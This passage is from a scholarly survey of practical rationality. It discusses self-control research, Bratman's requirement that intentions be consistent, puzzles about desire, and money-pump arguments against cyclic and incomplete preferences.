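A person can also treat one choice as a precedent for many. Suppose the woman faces the same pair of rewards every ten days and the next 50 is two days away. Considered alone, the 50 is worth 16.7 and the 100 is worth 12.5, so she favours the 50. If she believes she will choose the same way this time and the next four times, she can add up the values. The five smaller rewards are worth 25.4 in total and the five larger ones 26.3, so she favours waiting. Ainslie thinks that personal rules such as "never before noon" work in this way. But with discounting this steep, considering the five choices together wouldn't stop her from taking the first 50 once it was in front of her. She would do better to commit herself in advance, as the pigeons did.

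### How often people resist their desires

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Wilhelm Hofmann, Roy Baumeister and colleagues studied how often people actually act against their own ranking. They gave 205 adults in Germany devices that signalled several times a day for a week. At each signal, the participants reported whether they had a desire or had just had one, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it. This produced 7,827 reports of desires.

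Forty-seven percent of the desires conflicted at least somewhat with another goal, and people tried to resist 42 percent of all the desires. They acted on about 70 percent of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17 percent of those they did. So about 7 percent of all the desires were ones people tried to resist but acted on anyway.

This is the closest available figure for everyday weakness of will, but it isn't an exact measure. A person may try to resist a second coffee, then decide that it would do no harm, and drink it without acting against any judgement. Someone else may judge that she should stop watching television and not even try. Participants also reported their own resistance and success, and those who gave in may have preferred not to say that they had tried. People may also try to resist mainly when they expect to succeed. So the drop from 70 to 17 percent doesn't show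 how much resisting helped.

In a second article on the same project, *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist in Everyday Life* (2012), Hofmann, Kathleen Vohs and Baumeister compared kinds of desire. People reported the most intense desires for sleep and sex. Their desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, which supports Burdman's view that felt intensity isn't what makes addictive desires hard to manage. When people tried to resist a desire, they failed most often with desires to use media and to work.

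Hofmann and colleagues also found that people who had resisted more desires earlier in the day were less likely to resist the next one. They took this to support the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. Later experiments have given that theory little support. Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated a replication of one standard experiment in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. A later test in 36 laboratories, led by Vohs, found a very small effect. People may still get worse at resisting desires over a day, but this could be because they are more tired in the evening or meet stronger temptations then.

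Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017) used a similar method in *What's So Great About Self-Control?* They sampled the experiences of 159 university students for a week and asked at the end of the term how far they had achieved their goals. Students who had experienced more temptation achieved less, and the effort they had put into resisting made no detectable difference. This is a correlation in one group of students, but it fits Ainslie's advice to deal with a temptation before it arrives.

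### How far changed intentions change behaviour

Intentions predict behaviour fairly well, but this could be because people intend to do what they already do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran collected 47 experimental tests for *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) to find out what happens when an intention changes. In each test, researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, the treatment strengthened people's intentions, and the researchers then measured what people did.

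The average effect was *d* = 0.66 on intentions and *d* = 0.36 on behaviour, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 75 percent of the treated people had stronger intentions than the average person in the comparison group, but only about 64 percent did more of the behaviour than the average person there. Intentions had less effect when people had little control over the behaviour or were in circumstances that encourage habits.

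The effect is even smaller for exercise. Ryan Rhodes and Leanne Dickau (2012) combined 11 experiments on physical activity and found an effect of 0.45 on intentions but only 0.15 on behaviour. In *The intention-behaviour gap in physical activity*, Katharina Feil, Julian Fritsch and Rhodes (2023) combined studies of nearly 30,000 people and found that 48 percent of those who intended to be active did not follow through.

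Experiments like Webb and Sheeran's give better evidence about causes than Feil and colleagues' count, though a treatment that strengthens people's intentions may also change their behaviour in other ways, such as by reminding them to act. The count also doesn't show why people failed to do what they intended. Someone who plans to run on Tuesday but stays at home may have forgotten, sprained an ankle, changed her mind for a good reason, or sat on the sofa thinking that she ought to go. Only the last is weakness of will, and a researcher who asks about intentions in January and exercise in March can't distinguish it from the others. The researcher would have to ask her on Tuesday, while she was still on the sofa, what she thought it would be best to do.

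## Why an agent's goals must be achievable together

The methods for choosing goals described earlier discard any set of goals that the agent can't achieve together. They rest on the assumption that something is wrong with pursuing incompatible goals. It isn't obvious what that is, since people often want incompatible things without being irrational.

Suppose a woman has from two o'clock until half past five to run errands. She intends to get a haircut, have her tyres changed and collect her new glasses, and she believes that each errand will take an hour and a half. She has time for any two, which would take three hours, but not for all three, which would take four and a half. Her intentions can't all be carried out, even though no two of them conflict.

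Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, states the requirement that she breaks. An agent's intentions are *strongly consistent*, relative to her beliefs, if she could combine them all into one plan that could succeed while everything she believes is true. They are only *weakly* consistent if the plan is internally consistent but conflicts with her beliefs. The three errands are weakly consistent because they would all fit into a longer afternoon.

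The requirement depends on her beliefs, so she can break it even when her plan would work. Suppose the shops are open until seven, but she thinks they close at half past five. She could run all three errands, but she is planning something she believes is impossible. If the shops instead close at half past five and she thinks they close at seven, her plan will fail, but her only mistake is about the opening hours.

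She doesn't have to believe that she will succeed. Bratman imagines that he intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home but knows that he is absent-minded on his bike and may well ride past it. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, so his intention is consistent with his beliefs.

The definition has trouble with people who know one thing under two names without realizing it. A Roman who doesn't know that Cicero is also called Tully might intend to dine with Cicero and to avoid Tully. No possible future contains both, but he seems badly informed rather than irrational. Bratman notes that the consistency of beliefs raises similar problems, which he doesn't try to solve.

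### Coordination, belief and self-government

Bratman originally defended the requirement on practical grounds. Whatever people want, plans help them coordinate their own activities over time and with other people, and an inconsistent plan does this badly. The woman with three errands has booked the hairdresser and the garage, and has told her brother that she will have her glasses in time to drive him home. She will have to miss an appointment or let him down. Because she hasn't chosen which errand to drop, she may drop whichever comes last, even if it matters most. If she rushes to fit them all in, she may finish only one.

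This is a good reason to make a habit of keeping one's intentions consistent, but a weaker reason to call every inconsistency irrational, because a useful habit can have exceptions. Locking the front door is a good habit, but on most days an unlocked door would do no harm.

Other philosophers derive the requirement from a requirement on beliefs. On H. P. Grice's account, as Bratman describes it, someone who intends to do something wills it and believes that she will do it as a result. David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), treats an intention as a kind of belief, an expectation that helps make itself true. Such views are called *cognitivism*.

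If cognitivism is right, the woman believes that she will get a haircut, that she will have her tyres changed and that she will collect her glasses. She also believes that she can't do all three. These four beliefs can't all be true, so we can criticise her for inconsistent beliefs without a separate rule for intentions. Cognitivism also explains why it sounds odd to say, "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go."

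The absent-minded cyclist is a problem for this view, because he seems to intend to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will. A cognitivist could reply that intending to act requires only believing that one will *probably* do so. Bratman objects that people should be able to combine their rational intentions into larger ones. If someone has a 70 percent chance of keeping each of two independent appointments, her chance of keeping both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. On the weaker view, she could rationally intend to keep each appointment but could not rationally intend to keep both.

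The weaker view also fails to rule out the three errands. Suppose the woman expects to finish two of them and thinks she is equally likely to miss any of the three. Each errand then has a two-thirds chance of getting done. She can believe of each one that she will probably do it, without inconsistency, even though she knows she can't do all three.

Bratman's *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009) offers a third defence. It argues that people normally have a reason to keep their intentions consistent in each particular case, not just as a general habit, because consistency is part of governing oneself. Suppose a man intends to take a job in Leeds and also to stay in Cardiff, knowing that he can't do both. He has no settled position on whether to move, so whichever city he ends up in, he won't have got there by following a decision about where to live. He therefore has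 a reason to make up his mind if he has a reason to direct his own life.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya has raised a difficulty for this defence about intentions that a person can't change. Imagine a man who can't give up his intention to get drunk tonight, and who also intends to visit his sister in hospital. If he always had a reason to make his intentions consistent, he would have a reason to cancel the visit, since that is the only intention he can give up. It seems wrong that just being stuck with a bad intention could give him a reason to neglect his sister. Philosophers call this problem *bootstrapping*. Bratman claims only that people *normally* have a reason to make their intentions consistent. He could say that this man isn't governing himself where drink is concerned, and that cancelling the visit wouldn't change that.

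### Kolodny's objection

Niko Kolodny, in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), denies that there is any such requirement. In his view, people have reasons for and against particular actions and intentions, but no further duty to make their intentions fit together. Bratman calls philosophers who hold this view, including Raz, "myth theorists".

Kolodny's approach can explain where the man with a job offer in Leeds goes wrong. If he has better reasons to go, his intention to stay in Cardiff is a mistake, even if he had never thought of Leeds as settled. If he has better reasons to stay, his intention to go is the mistake. If the reasons are equally good, he can choose either city, but he still has a reason not to pursue both, because he would pay deposits on two flats and could live in only one.

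It can also explain why people believe in the requirement. When we hear that someone has two incompatible intentions, we can usually tell that at least one is a mistake before we know which, so we could easily conclude that the combination itself is the mistake.

To decide between Bratman and Kolodny, we need a case in which inconsistent intentions do no harm. Suppose the man forms both intentions on Monday, and the Leeds firm withdraws its offer on Tuesday, before he has spent any money. Kolodny can criticise only an intention that the man had good reason not to form. If the man's reasons for the two intentions were equally good, Kolodny may have nothing to criticise. Bratman can add that the man treated a question as settled when he hadn't settled it. That seems to be a fault, but a small one, and someone could accept this criticism without agreeing that the man was irrational.

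Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, goes further than Kolodny and argues that we can explain how people coordinate their own actions without supposing that intentions are mental states. If so, a requirement that such states be consistent would have nothing to apply to. Bratman's practical point would still hold in another form, because someone who is running three errands in an afternoon with time for only two cannot finish them all.

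### The video game

The hardest case for the requirement comes from Bratman himself. A man is playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each he has to guide a missile to a target. He is skilled, but the games are difficult and he doubts that he will hit either one. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. If both missiles are about to hit at the same moment, the machines shut down.

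Bratman gives no odds, so suppose the man has a 40 percent chance of success if he tries for one target and a 30 percent chance of hitting each if he tries for both. He can't hit both, so the two chances add up to a 60 percent chance of winning. The other 40 percent of the time, he misses or the machines shut down. Under these rules, trying for both is better than trying for one as long as it gives him more than a 20 percent chance of hitting each target.

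So it is reasonable for him to try for both. Suppose he then hits target 1, by skill and in the way he was trying to. He seems to have hit it intentionally. Many people would infer that he *intended* to hit it, on the principle that we intend to do whatever we do intentionally, which Bratman calls the Simple View. But the man was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so if he intended to hit target 1, he intended to hit target 2 as well. He knew he couldn't hit both, so his intentions would have been inconsistent and he would have been irrational, which he wasn't.

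Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false and that the player did not intend to hit either target. He may have intended to *try* to hit each target, or to hit one of the two. Either intention is consistent with his beliefs, so the requirement still holds.

A defender of the Simple View could say that the player intended only to hit *one of the targets*, and did that intentionally. That would fit someone who fires one gun at two targets close together. But Bratman's player watches each target separately and adjusts the missile aimed at it, and he stops trying to hit target 1 when he sees that he has hit it.

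Bratman thinks the difference between intending to hit a target and intending to try to hit it shows in what else the player plans. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would rule out plans that conflicted with hitting it, including a plan to hit target 2. But he is trying for both targets, so if each had its own prize, he wouldn't promise his daughter the prize for target 1.

Bratman also gives an example that involves no rival goals. A marathon runner knows that the race will wear down her sneakers, which are a family heirloom. If she notices this as she runs and carries on, she seems to wear them down intentionally. But she doesn't intend to wear them down, since she isn't looking for ways to do it. If this is right, Bratman has a reason to distinguish what people intend from what they do intentionally that doesn't depend on his video game example.

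Some philosophers still think that the player intends to hit both targets. As Núñez (2020) explains in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, they argue that trying to do something implies intending to do it, or that adopting something as a goal is the same as intending it. The player tries to hit each target and adopts hitting each one as a goal. If he is also rational, then rational people can have inconsistent intentions.

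Núñez offers these philosophers a weaker requirement. If an agent intends one thing and believes that *intending* a second would prevent the first, she shouldn't intend the second. The player doesn't believe that intending to hit target 2 would prevent him from hitting target 1, because he will probably miss target 2. So he can intend both. If target 2 were so easy that intending to hit it guaranteed success, that intention would prevent him from hitting target 1, and Núñez's requirement would rule out having both intentions.

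The proposal copies a change that philosophers have already made to the rule that people should intend the necessary means to their ends. John Broome imagines someone who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and has to be awake by six to catch the flight. A neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning, so he doesn't have to intend to wake up then. Philosophers therefore ask whether a person has to *intend* a necessary means, and Núñez asks the same kind of question about rival ends.

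Núñez claims only that people who are persuaded by the video game could accept the weaker requirement, not that it is correct. It seems too weak for the three errands. The woman has time for any two, so she needn't believe that intending to get a haircut would stop her from collecting her glasses or from changing her tyres. The requirement concerns conflicts between one end and another, but her conflict arises only among all three. Núñez's rule would apply if she also had a single intention to do both of the other errands and was sure that she would get the haircut if she intended to.

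Holton offers another alternative, *partial intention*. An intention is partial when the agent has it alongside one or more alternative intentions that serve the same end. The player has a partial intention to hit target 1 and another to hit target 2, and both serve his aim of winning the reward. Unlike full intentions, partial intentions don't have to be achievable together, though it would make no sense for an agent to have one she thought she couldn't achieve.

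This fits many ordinary situations. A woman who has applied for full-time jobs in Leeds and Cardiff may look at rents and schools in both cities. She is planning for each job, which is more than wanting it, but she doesn't sign a lease in either city. Bratman could say that she intends to *try* for each job. Holton's description may be a more natural fit for her research into rents and schools, since that research does nothing to get her either job.

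| | What the player intends | What happens to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | To try for each target, or to hit one of the two | It applies to all his intentions |
| Holton | Partially, to hit each target | It applies in full only to full intentions |
| Philosophers who think trying implies intending | To hit each target | They reject it, but could accept the weaker version from Núñez |

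The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Everyone in the table can agree that the player should shoot at both targets but shouldn't make any later plan that depends on hitting both. It matters most that goals be achievable together when the agent treats them as settled and bases further plans on them.

### Why desires are exempt

Bratman points out that if he knows he doesn't have time both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, he can still rationally want to do both, but he can't rationally *intend* to do both.

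None of the three defences of the requirement applies to desires. Someone who would like both to play and to finish a paper doesn't book a court or promise the paper to an editor for that reason alone, so his conflicting desires don't spoil his plans. He can want to play without believing that he will. He can also govern himself while wanting both, provided he decides which to do. Conflicting desires can even be useful, because if rain closes the court, he still wants to finish the paper.

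The contrast is especially clear if desires are feelings. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, proposes roughly that a person desires something if the thought of it would please her when she fully imagined it. The thought of an afternoon's basketball and the thought of a finished paper can both please her, even if she has time for only one. Fehige also considers a comparative version, on which she desires something if she would be happier imagining that it is so than imagining that it isn't. She could then still desire both basketball and the paper, but she couldn't desire both to phone her brother and not to phone him, because she can't be happier with each of these thoughts than with the other.

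So a ban on directly contradictory desires might seem harmless, at least for desires that already take everything into account. Chase Wrenn's *A Puzzle About Desire* presents an argument that even this ban leads to trouble. It begins with four assumptions about an ideally rational agent:

1. If she believes something, she knows that she believes it.
2. For anything she considers, she wants to believe it only if it is true.
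3. If she wants it to be the case that if P then Q, and she knows that P, then she wants Q.
4. She never wants both P and not-P.

"Wants" here means wanting something wholeheartedly after considering everything relevant. Each assumption looks reasonable. Now suppose that Sarah, an ideally rational Yankees fan, believes her team is losing and wants it not to be. By the second assumption, she wants it to be the case that if she believes the Yankees are losing, they are losing. By the first, she knows that she believes they are losing. By the third, she therefore wants them to be losing. But the fourth assumption forbids her from wanting this while also wanting them not to be losing.

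The same argument works for any belief, so it implies that an ideal agent would never want the world to differ from how she thinks it is. This conclusion is absurd. People often want something precisely because they think they don't have it, and it is not irrational to want one's team to be winning when it is behind.

One of the assumptions must be dropped or changed. Dropping the first wouldn't help much, since most fans know that they believe their team is losing. For desires in the ordinary sense, we can drop the fourth. Sarah may have a slight desire for the Yankees to be losing, so that she isn't mistaken, and a much stronger desire for them to be winning. The runner who wants a painful challenge and also wants to avoid the pain has conflicting desires of this ordinary kind.

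The fourth assumption is harder to drop for wholehearted desires, because someone who wants both P and not-P hardly seems to want either wholeheartedly. Christian Piller would drop the second assumption instead. He thinks a rational person wants to believe things if they are true and wants not to believe contradictions, but has no desire to believe things *only* if they are true. Wrenn objects that, on this view, a false belief is bad only because the believer misses a truth or contradicts themselves. Being wrong seems bad in itself, just as making a losing bet is worse than making no bet.

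The third assumption looks like the best one to give up, at least in its unrestricted form. Sarah's belief would match the score if the Yankees were losing, or if she stopped believing that they were. When she wants to avoid a false belief, she wants her *belief* to follow the score, and this gives her no reason to want the Yankees to lose. Similarly, in Wrenn's example, someone may want any murders that a person commits to be gentle, and know that the person is committing murders, but want there to be no murders at all.

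Wrenn defends the unrestricted assumption against another apparent counterexample, in which a man wants his friend to file for bankruptcy only if she can't pay her bills, and then learns that she has filed. He can give up his original desire rather than start wanting her to be unable to pay. This reply is reasonable in the man's case, but it doesn't work in Sarah's, because to give up her original desire she would have to stop minding whether her belief about the score was true.

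Wrenn's own tentative solution restricts the third assumption and adjusts the second and fourth. He suggests that wanting something to be so means preferring how things *would* be if it were so to how they would be if it weren't, considering only the possibilities that are relevant at the time. The relevant possibilities can change. For example, a diner called Bill wants the torte until his friend mentions the excellent cheesecake next door.

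When Sarah thinks about the game, the score can vary, and she prefers the possibilities in which the Yankees are winning. When she thinks about whether her beliefs are accurate, she holds the score fixed and lets her belief vary. If the Yankees are losing, she would rather not believe that they are winning. She never has to want them to lose. The third assumption now applies only when its condition, P, is true in every relevant possibility, and the ban on contradictory desires applies only within a single context.

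Wrenn doesn't consider this a complete solution. For example, he leaves open whether the possibilities that matter are those relevant to Sarah or to the person describing her. But giving up the unrestricted third assumption is enough to stop the argument, and someone can do that without accepting his whole theory of desire.

Measuring desires by degree, as decision theorists do, doesn't remove the problem entirely. They define the strength of a desire for P as the expected value of P minus the expected value of not-P. To calculate each expected value, we need to know how likely each outcome is given P or given not-P, which we find by dividing by the probability of P or of not-P. Suppose a woman is certain that she is in agony. The probability that she isn't in agony is then zero, and we can't divide by zero, so the strength of her desire not to be in agony is undefined.

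The philosopher David Lewis thought it was rash to be completely certain of anything that could have been otherwise. Wrenn replies that someone in agony can reasonably be certain that she is. He proposes replacing the ordinary probabilities with estimates of how likely each outcome *would* be if she weren't in agony. She can make these estimates even though she is certain that she is in agony. The two methods give the same result whenever the ordinary calculation is possible.

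## Whether preferences must be transitive and complete

Decision theorists also require an agent's preferences to be *transitive* and *complete*. Preferences are transitive if an agent who favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent either favours one or is indifferent between them.

Transitivity is a different kind of consistency from having goals that can all be achieved together, and a person can have either without the other. For example, a man who intends both to take a job in Leeds and to stay in Cardiff may rank Leeds first, Cardiff second and unemployment last. His ranking is transitive, but he can't carry out both intentions.

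For the opposite case, consider an example adapted from Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*. A tenant can choose between three flats at the same rent:

| | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |
| Flat B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Flat C | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |

Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats, A, B and C. She prefers A to B because A is bigger and has a shorter commute, B to C because B is bigger and has a better view, and C to A because C has a better view and a shorter commute. Her only goal is to rent one flat, so her preferences form a cycle even though none of her goals conflict.

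### The money pump

Suppose the tenant has flat C, and a rental agency charges £1 for each swap. She pays to swap C for B, then B for A, and then A for C. Each time she gets a flat she prefers to the one she had, but she ends up back in C and £3 poorer. The agency can then start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and many take it to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

The argument relies on several assumptions:

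- **She is willing to pay.** If she preferred B to C but wouldn't give up a penny to get it, the agency couldn't charge her. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there is some cost, perhaps a tiny one, that she would accept. The cost needn't be money. Thoma mentions the embarrassment of changing one's mind yet again.
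- **Her preferences stay the same.** If she got tired of moving, she might refuse the third swap.
- **She takes each offer separately.** She doesn't ask what the agency will offer next.
- **Someone could make her these offers.** Gustafsson needs only the possibility. He thinks that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck, including her luck in never meeting such an agency.

Few people ever encounter a money pump, so the mere possibility of one may not persuade someone who cares about the practical effects of cyclic preferences. Gustafsson accepts that his argument doesn't show that such preferences are harmful in practice, and claims only that they are irrational.

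### What foresight changes

Now suppose the tenant knows all three offers in advance and knows that the agency will stop if she refuses one. She can reason backwards from the last offer, a method called *backward induction*.

At the third offer she would have flat A and would pay £1 to swap it for C. So if she accepts the second offer, she will end up in C, having paid £3. If she refuses it, she will keep B, having paid £1. She prefers B to C, so she would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between C for nothing and B for £1. She pays £1 and stays in B, a reasonable price for a flat she prefers.

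Frederic Schick defended cyclic preferences in this way in 1986. But Wlodek Rabinowicz later showed that foresight doesn't help against a more persistent agency. Suppose the agency makes three offers in total, repeating any that she refuses. She would accept the last offer whatever it was, because she would want the swap. Working backwards, she finds that refusing the first offer leads to flat A at a total cost of £2, while accepting it leads to flat C at a total cost of £3. If she prefers C to A by more than £1, she accepts all three offers and pays £3 to end up with the flat she started with.

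This version has its own weakness, because to reason backwards she has to predict what she would do at points she could reach only by making a mistake. If she had made one foolish choice, she might have no reason to expect the next one to be sensible.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump without this weakness. Applied to the tenant, who starts in flat C, it has three offers, and the agency stops as soon as she accepts one:

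1. She can pay £1 to keep C and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap C for A, free of charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap C for B, free of charge.

If she refuses all three, she keeps C and pays nothing. But at the third offer she would take B, because she prefers it to C. So at the second offer she would be choosing between A and B, and would take A. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between A and C less £1. She prefers C, so she pays £1 to keep a flat that she could have kept for nothing.

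By this reasoning, she should accept at each step, and accepting ends the offers. Gustafsson therefore needs to assume only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, as long as she has made no mistakes so far. If she reached the third offer without a mistake, she would take B there. Knowing this, she should already have taken A, so she can't reach the third offer without a mistake. Similar reasoning shows that she can't reach the second without one either. If a penny's difference never changes any of her preferences, he can lengthen the series of offers until she pays more than a million dollars at the start.

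Paying £1 is the best she can do if she can't trust herself to refuse the later offers, and Gustafsson agrees that it is sensible given her preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't trust herself to refuse.

She could also say that she minds paying for something she could have had free. Then "C less £1, when I could have had C free" is a worse outcome than plain "C less £1", and she might prefer A to it. Gustafsson answers that we could make any series of choices look consistent if people could divide up outcomes however they liked. He allows them to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it isn't here. That judgement is open to dispute, since many people mind having paid unnecessarily as well as losing the money.

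Even a successful pump of this kind rules out only cycles, and preferences can fail to be transitive in other ways. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because he can't taste the difference. Transitivity would require him to be indifferent between one and three, but he can tell those apart and prefers three. He never prefers the cup with fewer lumps, so his strict preferences don't form a cycle. Gustafsson needs further assumptions to show that the coffee drinker is irrational.

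### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) describes a *resolute* agent, who chooses a plan at the start and then carries it out. A resolute tenant would plan to refuse all three offers. She would keep C without paying anything, even though she would otherwise have taken B at the third offer.

Resolute choice requires more of people than Bratman's account of intention does. On Bratman's account, Rosie the robot keeps to its plan by not comparing the alternatives, whereas the resolute tenant may compare B and C carefully at the third offer, find that she still prefers B, and refuse B anyway.

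Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In the first, the agent acts against her preference. He thinks this is irrational because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about, including any value she places on keeping to plans. A defender could say that the plan saves her £1. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but by the third offer she no longer faces the £1 charge. She can have B or C for nothing, and she prefers B.

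In the second version, adopting the plan changes her preferences, so she now prefers C to both A and B. Gustafsson takes this as a concession, because if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, there was something wrong with them.

This is a good reply if she gives up her cyclic preferences permanently. But she might change them for one afternoon, while she is dealing with the agency, and have them again the next day. It's less clear that she has then admitted to a fault in her preferences.

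### Doing well by one's desires

Both objections to resolute choice treat a person's preferences between whole options as the standard for judging her choices. Thoma rejects this standard in her thesis. As in her later work, she thinks such preferences come from weighing desires for simpler things, such as a good view or a short commute. She argues that a choice succeeds if it serves those basic desires.

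One of Thoma's arguments is that preferences between options can't explain why it is a mistake to be pumped. Suppose the tenant can choose freely between A, B, C and C less £1. Whatever she picks, she could have had something she prefers. She prefers C less £1 to A but not to B or C, and she prefers A to B but not to either version of C. So A and C less £1 each beat one rival and lose to two. Thoma concludes that no rule based only on preferences between the options could allow A and forbid C less £1, though only C less £1 is obviously a waste.

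Her conclusion is too strong, because Gustafsson uses a rule that does this. The rule forbids an option if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything the option beats. C less £1 beats only A, and the agent prefers plain C to both, so the rule forbids C less £1. It permits A because, although the agent prefers C to A, the agent doesn't prefer C to B, which A beats.

Thoma still has the more natural explanation of the mistake, which is that the tenant got nothing she wanted for her £1. If she had ended up in flat A, she would at least have gained some space in return for her longer commute.

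Even if basic desires are the standard and being money-pumped frustrates one of them for nothing, the tenant needn't give up her cyclic preferences. She only has to stop swapping in time. Her desires for space, a view and a short commute probably don't determine a single correct ranking of the flats. If she stays in A when the agency offers her C, she acts against one of her preferences, but her desires give her no grounds for complaint, because someone with the same desires could reasonably have ranked A above C.

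Thoma also discusses Warren Quinn's *self-torturer*, who wears a device that gives him electric shocks. It has 1,000 settings, and he gets $10,000 each time he agrees to go up by one. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to go up. But the top setting is so painful that he would give up his whole fortune to return to the first. Each of these preferences seems reasonable, yet together they form a cycle through all 1,000 settings. He has to stop somewhere, but his desires for money and for comfort don't determine whether he should stop at setting 300 or 301.

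The argument so far treats preferences as attitudes that a person can act against. Many economists instead define a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another. On this definition the tenant can't choose against her preference between two flats, because if she stays in A, she prefers A at that moment.

But her dispositions can change, which creates a new difficulty for the money pump argument. Suppose that on Monday and Tuesday she ranks the flats A, B, C, so she pays to move from C to B and then from B to A. By Wednesday she ranks them C, A, B, and she pays to move back to C. Both rankings are transitive, and both may suit her desires equally well, but she has lost £3. So a transitive ranking protects her only if she keeps it, and she could also protect herself with cyclic preferences that change at the right moment.

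Thoma concludes that the argument for avoiding cyclic preferences works only for people who want their choice dispositions to stay the same over time and regardless of what other options are available. Someone might want this because she likes to have settled how to trade off her desires. Such a person has a reason to adopt a ranking without cycles and keep it. Other people can avoid the money pump in other ways.

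A stable ranking also has a practical advantage, which Thoma acknowledges. A tenant who plans to change her preferences at the right moment has to foresee the agency's offers and remember which ones she has refused, and she may fail at either. Thoma sets this aside because she is discussing agents who know exactly which choices they will face. For anyone else, the risk of such mistakes is a reason to have stable preferences, even if they don't want them for their own sake.

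But stability can have drawbacks too. If the self-torturer permanently ranks setting 300 above 301, he would have to turn down $10,000 for that one step even when it was the only one offered.

### Options that a person can't rank

Completeness raises different problems. Suppose a graduate has offers from a law firm and an orchestra and doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one offer would make her prefer it. But when the law firm adds a £100 bonus, she still has no preference. Philosophers call this a *preferential gap*, and it makes her preferences incomplete.

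A-plus is the law job with the bonus, A is the law job without it, and B is the orchestra job. She prefers A-plus to A, but ranks neither of them against B. If she has A-plus, she may swap it for B, since she doesn't prefer A-plus to B. She may then swap B for A, since she doesn't prefer B to A. She has now lost £100, though in neither swap did she choose something she liked less than what she gave up.

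The tenant wanted each swap, whereas the graduate doesn't prefer to make either of hers. She might well stop at B, and then the other party has only traded one job for another. Gustafsson therefore doesn't consider this a convincing way to exploit someone, though he thinks it is irrational to make both swaps.

John Broome gives a more serious example, which Thoma discusses. God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham can't rank obedience against his son's life. He sets out up the mountain, then changes his mind halfway and takes Isaac home. Isaac now trusts him less, so the outcome is worse than if Abraham had stayed at home. Yet neither decision seems irrational on its own. Thoma suggests Abraham would look much less rational if he kept going up and down the mountain.

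#### Never settling for less than one gave up

The graduate could avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A-plus for B, she would refuse to swap B for A, because A is worse than A-plus.

If her preferences are transitive where they exist, she can always follow this policy in a series of swaps. Suppose nothing she has turned down is better than what she has now. If someone offers her something better than what she has, she can take it. The new option can't be worse than anything she turned down, because then what she has now would be worse than that too. If the new offer isn't better, she can keep what she has.

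One objection to resolute choice is that it requires the resolute tenant to refuse a flat she prefers. The graduate's policy also avoids this objection, because it only settles choices that her preferences leave open and so never requires her to refuse a job she prefers.

Gustafsson objects that it makes her choice depend on the law job with the bonus, which is no longer available once she has the orchestra job. He thinks whether she takes the law job without the bonus should depend only on the options she still has, a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*. He considers the lost bonus a sunk cost, like the price of a cinema ticket when the film turns out to be bad.

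He thinks her mistake comes earlier. If she knows she will be able to swap B for A, she shouldn't give up A-plus for B. Doing so might leave her with something worse than A-plus and can't get her anything she prefers to it. He thinks this is true even if she is certain she would stop at B, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later.

This precaution stops her from losing the £100, but Gustafsson uses it to build another pump. Suppose she has the law job without the bonus, and a pound or two makes no difference to how she compares law with music. An agency makes her four offers and stops when she accepts one:

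1. Pay £1 to keep the law job and hear no more offers.
2. Pay £2 to keep the law job and hear no more offers.
3. Swap the law job for the orchestra job, free of charge.
4. Swap the law job for the orchestra job and pay £1.

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. At the third, she should take the orchestra job, because refusing could leave her with that job less £1 and can't lead to anything she prefers. At the second, she is therefore choosing between the law job less £2 and the orchestra job, and might choose either. So refusing the first offer could leave her with the law job less £2, and can't get her anything she prefers to the law job less £1. She therefore accepts the first offer, and pays £1 to keep a job that she could have kept for nothing.

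The policy of never settling for less would protect her here too. She wouldn't pay £2 after refusing to pay £1 to keep the law job, and she wouldn't pay £1 to swap to the orchestra after refusing to swap for free. So she can predict that if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with one of the two jobs and pay nothing. Neither outcome is worse than the law job less £1, so she has no reason to pay.

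The case against incomplete preferences depends heavily on separability. Comparing the policy to a sunk cost isn't entirely fair. Someone who sits through a bad film because he paid for the ticket does something he would rather not do, whereas the graduate can't rank the two jobs and has to choose between them somehow. If she could reasonably toss a coin, it's hard to see why she couldn't take the bonus into account instead.

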